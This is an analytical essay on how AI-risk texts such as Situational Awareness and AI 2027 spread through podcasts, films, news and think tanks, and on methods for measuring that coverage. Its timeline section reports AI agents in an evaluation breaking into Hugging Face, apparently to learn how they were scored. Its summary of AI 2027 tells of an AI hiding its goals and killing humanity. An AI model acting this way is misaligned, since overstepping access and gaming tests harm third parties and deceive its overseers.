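The idea of nuclear winter reached the public through an article in a Sunday supplement. Two long texts, self-published online, brought the current AI risk narrative much of its audience. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) circulated mostly among technologists, investors and officials. *AI 2027* (April 2025) also reached people with no professional interest in AI.

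### An essay for investors and officials

Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties when he self-published the 165-page essay in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He had graduated from Columbia University at 19, at the top of his class, and had worked for the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed. In 2023 he joined the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI far smarter than people. OpenAI officially fired him for leaking internal information. According to Fortune (2025), he maintains that he was fired over a memo criticising the company's security, but OpenAI denies that this was the reason.

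The abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the notice for a seminar he gave that September, outlines the extrapolation at the center of Aschenbrenner's argument. He estimated that the computing power behind leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and the efficiency of their algorithms by another half, for a combined factor of ten each year, or 10,000 over four years. In the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, models had gone from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student, so he expected another similar jump. He concluded that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible".

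The hedge in that sentence was dropped on the day of publication. Aschenbrenner launched the essay on 4 June 2024 in a four-and-a-half-hour conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who told listeners that he had learned much of what he knew about AI from Aschenbrenner and two other friends. Patel's post advertising the episode, reproduced in Aschenbrenner (2024), *Dwarkesh podcast on SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, gave the forecast as "unhobblings + scaling = 2027 AGI", where "unhobbling" is Aschenbrenner's word for changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent. Six days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On Dwarksh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, roughly accepted the premise about capabilities and timelines so that he could discuss the consequences. He was open about this, and it is a sensible way to handle a long argument, but anyone who first learned of the essay from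 his post saw the date presented as an assumption. A text-to-speech service then released the post as a podcast.

Fortune reported that founders, investors and national security officials passed the essay around, but it gave no readership numbers. Ivanka Trump praised the essay on social media. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought on first reading it that some general would see it and decide that it required action. Aaronson had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI. All of this is evidence that the essay reached powerful people, but it doesn't show how many of them read all 165 pages. Aschenbrenner also launched a hedge fund alongside the essay, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Investing in the fund is a form of action, but the fund had also gained 47% in half a year, which is reason enough to invest even without a view on AGI.

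An expert on AI governance told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had nicely packaged what was already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories. Safety researchers had used "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, one of the preconditions for losing control of it. Aschenbrenner applied the phrase to governments and investors who understand how soon AGI may arrive and what the United States would lose by falling behind. Some researchers who worried about extinction concluded that he had sold out. Aaronson feared that people who wanted to build AI faster to beat China would use the essay, whatever Aschenbrenner believed. Dubach later checked the essay's dated forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that they held up better on computing and energy than on politics.

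### AI 2027 and its audience

*AI 2027* had five authors, who had more of a record as forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which put about $2 million of his shares at risk. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had written a scenario that anticipated $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the team's material, and the team wrote that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours" (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

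The story begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants that can do tasks such as ordering a burrito. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, then builds a series of systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, that take over its research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up. After OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 may be hiding its real goals, the scenario splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the government brings in outside overseers, and a small committee ends up controlling a superintelligence that mostly serves people well. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and threw away one complete draft before starting again.

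Patel's podcast was again among the first to cover the scenario, this time with Kokotajlo and Alexander as guests. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025) lists the other publicity from the first few weeks. Team members appeared on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show and a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Other people soon presented the scenario without them. One YouTuber went through it page by page, and the statistician Nate Silver discussed it with the writer Maria Konnikova on their podcast.

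The essay reached its largest audience later, through a video. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and promotes work on AI risk, spent nine weeks and about $160,000, including staff time, making it. Its staff had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views, and by December 2025 the video had 8.9 million.

| What somebody counted | Number | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the *AI 2027* site, first weeks | Almost 1 million | The authors |
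| Views of the Patel interview, first weeks | 166,000 | The authors |
| Views of the 80,000 Hours film, to December 2025 | 8.9 million | The producers |
| Hours that people spent watching that film | 1.4 million | The producers |
| Views of a discussion on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, April 2025 | 155,480 | The platform |
| Views of a full Chinese translation, April 2025 | 105 | The platform |

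We can't add these rows together, since one person may appear in several, and none of them measures readership. The authors claimed almost a million visitors, but promoters of the scenario later wrote that over a million people had read it in the first few weeks, and by 2026 some were writing that millions had. A visit to the opening page is weak evidence that someone reached an ending, though millions may have read the scenario by now.

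The film's figures show how large that gap can be. The average view lasted a little over nine minutes, or 29% of the running time. Some people watched all of it, but a typical viewer probably saw the beginning of the story and neither ending. Only about 4% of the traffic came from outside YouTube, so few views came from links that people sent one another directly, and probably many more came from YouTube's recommendations. 80,000 Hours announced the film in a newsletter to 500,000 people, but the share of people who clicked on it rose afterwards, as YouTube offered it to strangers.

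### Why it travelled

*AI 2027* is easy to retell because each episode is dated to a month or season, the systems have names and numbers, and people can repeat the plot without understanding the technical argument. The first Chinese press article, which appeared less than a day after the launch, reduced the 71 pages to eight dated lines. One line put the coming system's computing power at 10^27 operations, and the line for December 2027 gave humans only months left to control their future. The supporting research would not have fitted into eight lines, and the authors had put it on a separate page.

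Advocates of AI safety disagree about whether this explains the spread. Some credit the research, which took up most of the team's effort and gave experts such as Yoshua Bengio a reason to recommend the result. Others see the main text as advocacy, with the research kept separate for readers who are still curious at the end, and they want more researchers to do the same. Publicity is another possible explanation, because the team spent weeks on podcasts. The Hungarian site Qubit, in *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), attributed part of the excitement to Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his shares.

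Server logs could directly test whether the research persuaded ordinary readers, because a fair share of them would have had to open it. But the team's early report gave one figure for the website and none for the supplements. A flaw in the research provides an indirect test. Within weeks, a reader showed that one of the two timeline models barely responded to its starting point, so it produced AGI within a few years even when the starting ability was set absurdly low. The team admitted that it had built that part quickly and said it had relied more on the other model. The audience kept growing by millions. Most of those people cannot have depended on that model being right, although they may well have been reassured that the team had models at all.

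Retellings by other people are better evidence, because the story stays the same while the presenter changes. The BBC World Service made a video about *AI 2027* that did unusually well for the BBC, and another YouTuber's video about it did eight times as well as her average. The 80,000 Hours team then made a second film at similar cost, about the episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. It had 2.7 million views by December 2025, less than a third of the first film's total, though it had been out three months less. The authors' publicity can't account for this pattern. But 80,000 Hours picked the BBC's and the YouTuber's videos because they had succeeded, and nobody has counted the videos about *AI 2027* that did poorly. The second film's audience also suggests that production quality drew many viewers whatever the subject.

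A year-by-year story was not enough on its own either. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had the same format, and much of it came true, but it reached a far smaller audience. It had no professional writer or dedicated website, and the public had not yet used ChatGPT.

The explanations may apply to different stages. In the Bass model, the authors' records, Bengio's recommendation and the weeks of podcasts would raise p, which measures outside influence, because they brought the scenario to people who had never heard of it. A plot that listeners can repeat would raise q, which measures imitation. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "blew up bigger than expected", which is consistent with imitation spreading it more than the team's own plans did. Researchers could test more of this by giving randomly chosen readers versions with and without the dates, the second ending or the authors' credentials,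 and counting how many readers pass each version on.

### What retellings left out

Chinese coverage is the best-documented case of how a forecasting essay changes as it spreads. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) examined nine articles, videos and posts, mostly from the first few days. An eight-line timeline that ran on the widely read platforms Sina Finance and The Paper left out China, although rivalry with China drives much of the plot. Someone uploaded 46 minutes of the three-hour Patel interview with Chinese subtitles, stopping before the sections on China and misalignment. The most faithful short retelling had 24 views. It was labeled science fiction, which may be how its author got away with mentioning Taiwan. Several items gave the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71, so the writers were probably copying one another.

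This was probably self-censorship, since the original website stayed open to readers in China. The result was a different argument, because without a rival OpenBrain has little reason to ignore its own warning signs, and ignoring them is what leads to the race ending.

Some retellings also left out one of the two endings. One Chinese blogger described only the race, while a video presenter covered the slowdown and told viewers to look up the race for themselves. The authors also simplified the endings. In 2025 they described the slowdown as the more hopeful ending, but a year later they summarised *AI 2027* as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Both descriptions fit the slowdown, in which a few people hold all the power, but only the first makes it sound desirable.

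The most consequential detail lost was the uncertainty about the date. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive (the mode of their probability distributions). The year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived (the median) can be far from the mode, and in their forecasts it was later. They therefore did not think AGI would probably arrive by 2027.

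| AGI arrives in | Probability | Probability by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7% | 7% |
| **2027 (mode)** | **15%** | **22%** |
| 2028 | 11% | 33% |
| 2029 | 8% | 41% |
| 2030 | 6% | 47% |
| **2031 (median)** | **5%** | **52%** |
| 2032–2035 | 14% | 66% |
| 2036–2045 | 18% | 84% |
| Later, or never | 16% | 100% |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but gives a 78% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median is 2031, four years after the mode, because AGI can't arrive much earlier than 2026 but could arrive much later. Someone who remembers only "2027" will probably decide that the forecaster was wrong if 2028 begins without AGI, even if every number in the table was reasonable. Remembering only "2031" is also misleading, because it leaves out the 22% chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

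A scenario tends to follow the mode, because its authors write down what they think is most likely to happen at each step. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published *AI 2027*, gave an example in which a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and any of them would slow AI down. Each probably won't happen, so the scenario leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so some delay is more likely than not. A scenario built from the most likely event at each step will therefore usually be too fast.

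The authors had made this point on their blog within weeks of the launch, but they did not add it to the scenario's opening page until 22 November 2025. By then the film was out, and the scenario had been public for nearly eight months with 2027 in its title. They wrote in the note that "2027 was our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication", that "our medians were somewhat longer", and that "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built".

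Newspapers went further and attached the year to the wrong event. In January 2026 tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian summary of a Guardian article on the authors' revised dates, stated in its headline that Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027. Neither ending has the world end in 2027. The text of tportal's article gave 2027 only as the team's most likely date for fully autonomous programming and put the extinction in the middle of 2030. *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a summary of the same Guardian article by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, put it in the mid-2030s.

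### A plan instead of a forecast

Readers of *AI 2027* also wanted to know what to do. In a question-and-answer session on Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, one reader said that most people he knew who took the scenario seriously had responded with "hopeless, inert despair". A team member replied that a "playbook" of recommendations was coming. The playbook took more than a year to appear, and in that time JD Vance became the scenario's most prominent reader.

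AI Futures Project published the playbook, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. It has the same form, a detailed story with more than a dozen supplements, but it recommends a course of action. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Companies publish all their AI research, dozens of firms catch up with the leaders, and each country keeps the ability to destroy the other's computing power if the other cheats. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

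So the year in the title, unlike the one in *AI 2027*, is the date on which superintelligence arrives if governments do as the authors advise. It is not a modal or median forecast. The authors still expect AI companies to build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years if nobody intervenes. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explained the name in their launch post, but a reader who sees the two titles together could easily conclude that they now expect superintelligence thirteen years later than they did before.

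The team easily got attention this time. Axios' *First look* (2026) ran interviews with Kokotajlo and Larsen on launch day. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but was not a named author, presented Plan A to his subscribers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* as a minimum that any politician's AI policy should be able to beat. The Washington Post covered the plan, and Kokotajlo discussed it on the popular podcast *The Diary of a CEO* and, at the end of July, with 80,000 Hours.

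Critics of *AI 2027* had mostly argued about what would happen and when, and its authors could offer them bets. One sceptic bet $100 that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" stage by the end of 2028. Objections to *AI 2040* concerned what people should want and what governments would ever do. Semafor's *View* said the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* separated reasons the plan would fail on its own terms from reasons it would destroy things that its author values. Mowshowitz listed the ten main objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* and found that the list left out a large share of the comments he had received. In an online thread that Tremlett (2026) started about the plan, the first commenter doubted that policymakers were the audience for such texts at all.

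Kokotajlo described the plan's purpose to reporters in two ways. He told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis and that he hoped people with more political skill would turn it into something compelling. He told the Washington Post, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, that he predicted an American president would one day panic about AI and hoped ideas like Plan A would already be in the public debate by then. The second account closely matches Kingdon's advice that advocates should have a solution ready before the policy window opens. On that view, a plan can succeed with a small audience if the right few hundred people remember it.

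*AI 2040* is also a rough test of the explanations for the success of *AI 2027*. It came from much the same team, with at least as much research and easier access to the press. If those factors mattered most, it should spread about as far as *AI 2027* did. Visitor counts and more time would make the test better, but there is one early sign. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for two months at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The Argentine newspaper Perfil reported that the episode had made *AI 2027*, by then 17 months old, newly relevant, and retold the scenario at length, from the automation of AI research to the biological weapon. The article did not mention *AI 2040*, the plan that the same group had published two months earlier. A story about the danger of superintelligence fits coverage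 of a resignation over that danger, and a newspaper may have less use for a treaty proposal until governments start negotiating one.

Perfil told its readers that the authors had considered 2027 the most likely year and did not know when AGI would come, but it left out the later medians. The Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin had included the medians that July in its article *AI 2027*. The November note was reaching people who returned to the website more than a year after the title had reached a wider audience.

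## News coverage and the part played by events

Journalists may often write about AI risk in response to events but draw on older arguments when they do, as in Perfil's article on Jacob Coxon's resignation. Testing this requires a measure of coverage, and the available measures give very different impressions of how much there is.

### Counting articles

The simplest way to measure news coverage is to count articles that contain a word. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language news organisations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. They then had a language model list each article's three main topics and kept the 8,924 articles in which AI was one of them. More than four in five of the original articles had therefore mentioned AI only in passing or matched by accident.

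A longer list of words can identify a theme such as danger. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund looked for language about risk and harm, and about related subjects such as deception, weapons and crime. The share of AI articles with at least one such passage rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% afterwards. Few of those articles may have been about extinction, since an article on email fraud would count. The researchers also noticed more references to "AI risks" that never explained which risks, and a word list can't classify those by type of risk.

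Topic models find groups of words that occur in similar contexts, and researchers then decide what each group is about. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) built such models from 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts. They labelled one group of words from Twitter, which included "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out", as existential risk. The closest group in the newspapers combined "doomsday" with "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons", so it probably mixes fear of extinction with the older campaign against killer robots. The method is useful for discovering what people talk about, but it gives poor estimates of how often they talk about extinction.

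In most recent studies, researchers define categories, a language model assigns each article or reported harm to one of them, and people check a sample by hand. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds, and precision is the share of its labels that are correct. The measured share of a category equals the true share multiplied by recall and divided by precision. With a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.63, for example, a measured share of 7.2% corresponds to a true share of 6.5%. The two kinds of error partly cancel, but a trend is reliable only if recall and precision both stay constant. If journalists start writing "loss of control" about hacked servers, precision will fall and the measured share will rise, even if extinction gets no more coverage.

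### A rising count and a falling share

The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about losing control of AI | 100 | 200 |
| All AI articles | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| All news articles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Loss of control as a share of AI news | 10% | 5% |
| Loss of control as a share of all news | 0.1% | 0.2% |

An advocate could truthfully report that coverage had doubled, and a sceptic that its share of AI news had halved. The share of all news better measures exposure, because a regular newspaper reader would see twice as many of these articles in the second year. The share of AI news shows how well the loss-of-control frame competes with others, such as jobs, new products and rivalry with China.

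The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors press reports of AI incidents and hazards. It found that incidents were getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) therefore uses proportions, and sorts 14 themes by whether their share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) measures AI-risk articles as a share of what the Wall Street Journal publishes each year. By that measure, AI risk was a minor subject before 2016 and has been a persistent one since.

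### What the articles were about

The best estimate of how much coverage concerns extinction comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a large news database for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, using 41 keywords, and kept those from established outlets with a political rating. They could retrieve the text of only 26% of these, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. That left 42,853 articles from 27 countries, of which 16,312 reported some harm or risk from AI.

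Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles. This category covered extinction, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that works against human interests. Societal risks appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%. An article could fall into several categories. Of all 42,853 AI articles, about 2.8% mentioned existential risk.

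Some of the other 93% of risk articles were also about future harms. Half of the societal category is economic risk, which includes predictions that AI will replace workers, and an article about jobs in 2035 is as speculative as many about extinction. The classifier was unreliable across the full set of categories, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.60. The researchers therefore reported only six of their twelve categories, each with a recall of at least 0.70.

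*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, covers the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It uses the same database and months, so its results are not an independent confirmation. The team retrieved 31,252 articles, 17.5% of those they wanted, and found harms in 12,385. A language model then sorted 36,793 harms into the seven categories of a risk taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model did much better on this task, scoring 0.90 against 300 harms the researchers had labelled by hand.

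Priorities varied by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African risk articles but only 25.1% of Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. The taxonomy groups extinction with software that doesn't work well, under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category's highest shares were 21.4% in Israel and 20.0% in the United States. Extinction must account for less than that, which is consistent with the 7% in the global study.

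For the United States, the researchers also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The percentages are shares of each group's risk articles.

| Risk category | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
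| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets meant different things by discrimination, so the table may be misleading in suggesting that right-leaning outlets worry more about it. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that chatbots favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match.

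On AI safety, left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about unreliable products, such as chatbots with guardrails that are easy to break, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control. The global study found a similar difference, with existential risk appearing in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles about risk and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets'. The American evidence is limited because only about 460 of the 7,893 articles came from right-leaning outlets. Paywalls also excluded many subscription newspapers, which may be the ones officials are most likely to read.

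Smaller studies also found that extinction was a minority subject. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles about short-term risks increased most in the Swedish press after ChatGPT's release, while articles about long-term risks increased less and most articles did not argue about risk at all. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American dailies gave more space to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures.

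Much of the apparent alarm in North American coverage of AI reflects the generally negative tone of North American news. Piper and Pearman compared coverage in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024, using language models to extract the moral of each story. North American stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, but the gap fell to 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for how negative each article was. North American articles about AI were less likely to be negative than those about other subjects (an estimated 33.1% compared with 40.8%). Forecasters who use the tone of AI coverage to gauge alarm should first adjust for the usual tone of the news.

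Anthis and colleagues also interviewed AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 taking part both times. One of the three debates they identified was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Participants tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, and seldom weighed one against the other. One said he stops listening when he hears a word like "catastrophic". The researchers warn that a message such as "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may lose its second half as it spreads and end up attracting investors. Their example is Sam Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding advocate of slowing AI down, played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. This mechanism is plausible, but the study did not measure whether frames have any effect.

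### July to November 2026

All of the samples above end before July 2026. The most recent is from CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026), a commercial analysis of 6,006 articles from 45 markets between January and June. Its main theme is that AI's image was changing from a productivity tool to strategic infrastructure.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The table lists this incident and the most prominent letters, warnings and claims that followed.

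| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Disclosure |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | Finding |
| July | Open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | Argument |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Warning |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Argument |
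| Mid-November | An Anthropic mathematician claims a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claimed advance |
| 21 November | March Against AI Extinction in London | Protest |
| 22 November | Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warns of losing control | Warning |

Amodei's title is close to that of the July letter, but a shared phrase is weak evidence of influence.

Only one of the nine rows is an incident in which AI systems did something harmful. Coxon, Amodei and Wang made statements, which they could do because they already accepted some version of the argument. Treating all nine rows as "events" would therefore overstate the effect of incidents. Databases can also mix arguments with incidents. The OECD's monitor of incidents and hazards has an entry dated 1 December 2026 for a warning from Leopold Aschenbrenner that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset prices. A comparison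 of incidents with arguments based on that monitor would count some of the arguments as hazards.

### Testing one event at a time

An interrupted time series estimates how a measure changed after an event, compared with where it was already heading. Let Y be the share of AI articles that mention loss of control on day t, and let T be the day of the event. The usual model is

Y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D + e

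where D is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The first two terms describe the existing trend. The jump on the day of the event is c, the change in slope afterwards is d, and e is daily noise. A large c with d near zero means that coverage moved to a new level, while a large c with a negative d means a spike that faded. Researchers need several undisturbed weeks on each side of T. They also have to correct for weekends, and for the tendency of each day's coverage to resemble the day before's. Coverage of another technology over the same weeks would help to rule out changes that affected all news.

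Anyone modelling the effect of the break-in would first have to choose T, the date of the jump. A jump on 16 July would reflect an attack on a technology company, whereas a jump after 20 July could reflect the discovery that AI agents had carried it out, if the public learned of it then. OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August, which could have produced another rise. The July letter needs its own term because it appeared in the same month as the first two possible jumps.

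In September the problem is worse, because only four days separate Coxon's resignation from Amodei's essay. Suppose that loss of control appeared in 4% of AI articles until 7 September, in 10% from the 8th to the 11th, and in 14% from the 12th. If the resignation raised the share by a steady 6 points, the essay added 4. If news of the resignation was still spreading and would have brought the share to 14% anyway, the essay added nothing. If interest in the resignation had died out by the 12th, the essay added 10 points. All three readings fit the data equally well, because they differ only in what they assume about the resignation's effect from the 12th onward.

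Journalists at the time disagreed in the same way. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, from 17 September, attributed the alarm to Coxon. Six days later, the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) dated the more heated debate to when several executives supported slowing AI down. Other events that month included the paper by 22 researchers on automated AI research, a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence, and Anthropic's report that it had blocked attempts to misuse its AI, including for research that could have led to biological weapons. A model with a separate term for each event would have more quantities to estimate than a few days of data can support.

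Wang's statement came one day after the London march and within days of the claimed proof. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, described the statement as an implicit reaction to that claim. If so, the model's assumptions fail for another reason. They require an event to be independent of whatever was already raising coverage, and executives tend to speak on a subject when it is in the news. American congressional elections had also taken up much of the news early that month, so AI's share of all news would probably have risen after them even if Wang had posted nothing.

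Researchers can recover some of the lost information by recording which events each article names. The number of articles that mention Coxon and none of the others is a reasonable lower bound on the coverage his resignation produced. Researchers still can't tell how much each event contributed to an article that mentions both him and Amodei.

### Would the incidents have been enough?

Earlier writing on AI risk arguably supplied the frame for the coverage, because the break-in itself had little to do with extinction. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. A reporter could present that as a security failure, corporate carelessness or an early sign of humans losing control, and the third reading requires some prior idea of what loss of control would look like.

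The scenarios in the September coverage were also old, so the incidents of 2026 can't have been their source. The Week's *AI*, an explainer from June 2023, had already listed engineered pathogens, a nuclear war that AI tricks leaders into starting, attacks on infrastructure, and an AI that sacrifices humanity to make paper clips. The Los Angeles Times' list in September 2026 included pathogens, nuclear war and paper clips. Origo's *Áram nélkül, éhezve, káoszban* (2026), a Hungarian article prompted by Coxon's resignation, listed pathogens and attacks on infrastructure.

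Coxon gave few details, writing that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Scripps News got them from Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Larsen suggested that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. People who had written the long texts were therefore also interpreting the news for a general audience.

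The opposing case is that journalists didn't need the essays, because films had already made stories about machines turning on people familiar. Anthis and colleagues think that humanlike science-fiction technology, as in *The Terminator*, may be among the most common frames for AI. Origo explained a takeover by comparing the AI to Skynet, the computer system in those films. The press had other comparisons to use too. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change in all three newspapers it studied.

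News coverage also depends heavily on events. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a study of the British press in 2018, in which nearly 60% of AI articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. By that standard, AI agents breaking into a well-known company would have been a big story even if nobody had written about superintelligence. The extinction frame was available throughout 2023 and 2024, yet existential risk appeared in only about 7% of articles about AI risk.

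However, arguments have sometimes drawn attention without an incident. The extinction statement of May 2023 did so, and in October 2025 the Fox News media column *Apocalypse Now?* asked why the media were "suddenly freaking out about AI". Its examples were opinion pieces in the New York Times and the Washington Post, the first of which relied on Yoshua Bengio's fear that AI would engineer a pathogen. The column is only one columnist's impression, but it suggests a wave of apocalyptic coverage nine months before the break-in.

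The two cases partly concern different stories. The break-in would have made news on its own, as a hack. The extinction stories of September depended on existing arguments, because readers can't make sense of a resignation over a danger unless they can be told what the danger is. It is less clear that the stories depended on the essays in particular, since films supply much of the same picture. Origo's article took Skynet from the films and "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or loss of control, from AI researchers.

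The increased coverage included objections to the narrative, and readers who first heard of it that month often saw both in the same article. Scripps News also quoted Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who objected that the predictions can't be proved or disproved. The biologist and computer scientist Eric Xing told Scripps that making a pathogen requires so many exact steps that an attempt would probably fail. In the Los Angeles Times, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade called the arguments science fiction that helps AI companies recruit.

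Researchers could separate the influence of the essays from that of the films by looking for ideas that only the essays emphasise, such as automated AI research leading to a rapid takeoff. Wang's statement contains nearly every step of that sequence, so *The Terminator* is an unlikely source for it. Researchers could also check how reporters covered AI incidents in the spring of 2026, when the essays and films were as available as they were in July. The AI Incident Database (2026), which collects press reports of AI failures and misuse, recorded mostly deepfake scams between February and April, along with a clear cluster of incidents involving AI agents. If reporters covered the spring incidents as ordinary software failures, then neither the essays nor the films were enough to turn an incident into a story about losing control, and the scale of the July attack or the identity of its victim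 probably made the difference.

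## Think tanks, funders and policy staff as carriers

Few legislators will read all 71 pages of *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project, which produced it, leaves most of the work of reaching them to others. In a reply to readers on the project's blog, Daniel Kokotajlo ranked being correct first and explaining the ideas to a wide audience second, and wrote that "targeting specific powerful groups is maybe third priority". The team talks to people in government, but he expected others to be better at advocacy.

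Intermediaries such as think tanks, funders and policy staff change an argument in several ways. They shorten it so that a busy person will read it, add a request that the person has the power to grant, and restate the danger in terms the audience already cares about. They also lend it their name, since a congressional aide who would ignore a blogger's forecast may open a memo from RAND. Each change makes the argument easier to act on but can also remove one of the five links.

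### From *AI 2027* to a request for audits

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published its version on 3 April 2025, the day *AI 2027* came out. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) reduces the scenario to four steps:

1. AI agents are expensive and often bungle tasks.
2. They become reliable enough to help with AI research.
3. They match the best human experts at it.
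4. They make breakthroughs faster and more cheaply than people do.

A further paragraph covers late 2027, when tens of thousands of AI researchers run in one data centre and the best human researchers can only watch. The account therefore conveys automated research and takeoff well, but it gives misalignment only one vague sentence, about systems whose capabilities and motivations have outrun safety measures. It omits both endings, so readers learn that a "crisis" is coming but not that everyone dies in one version of it.

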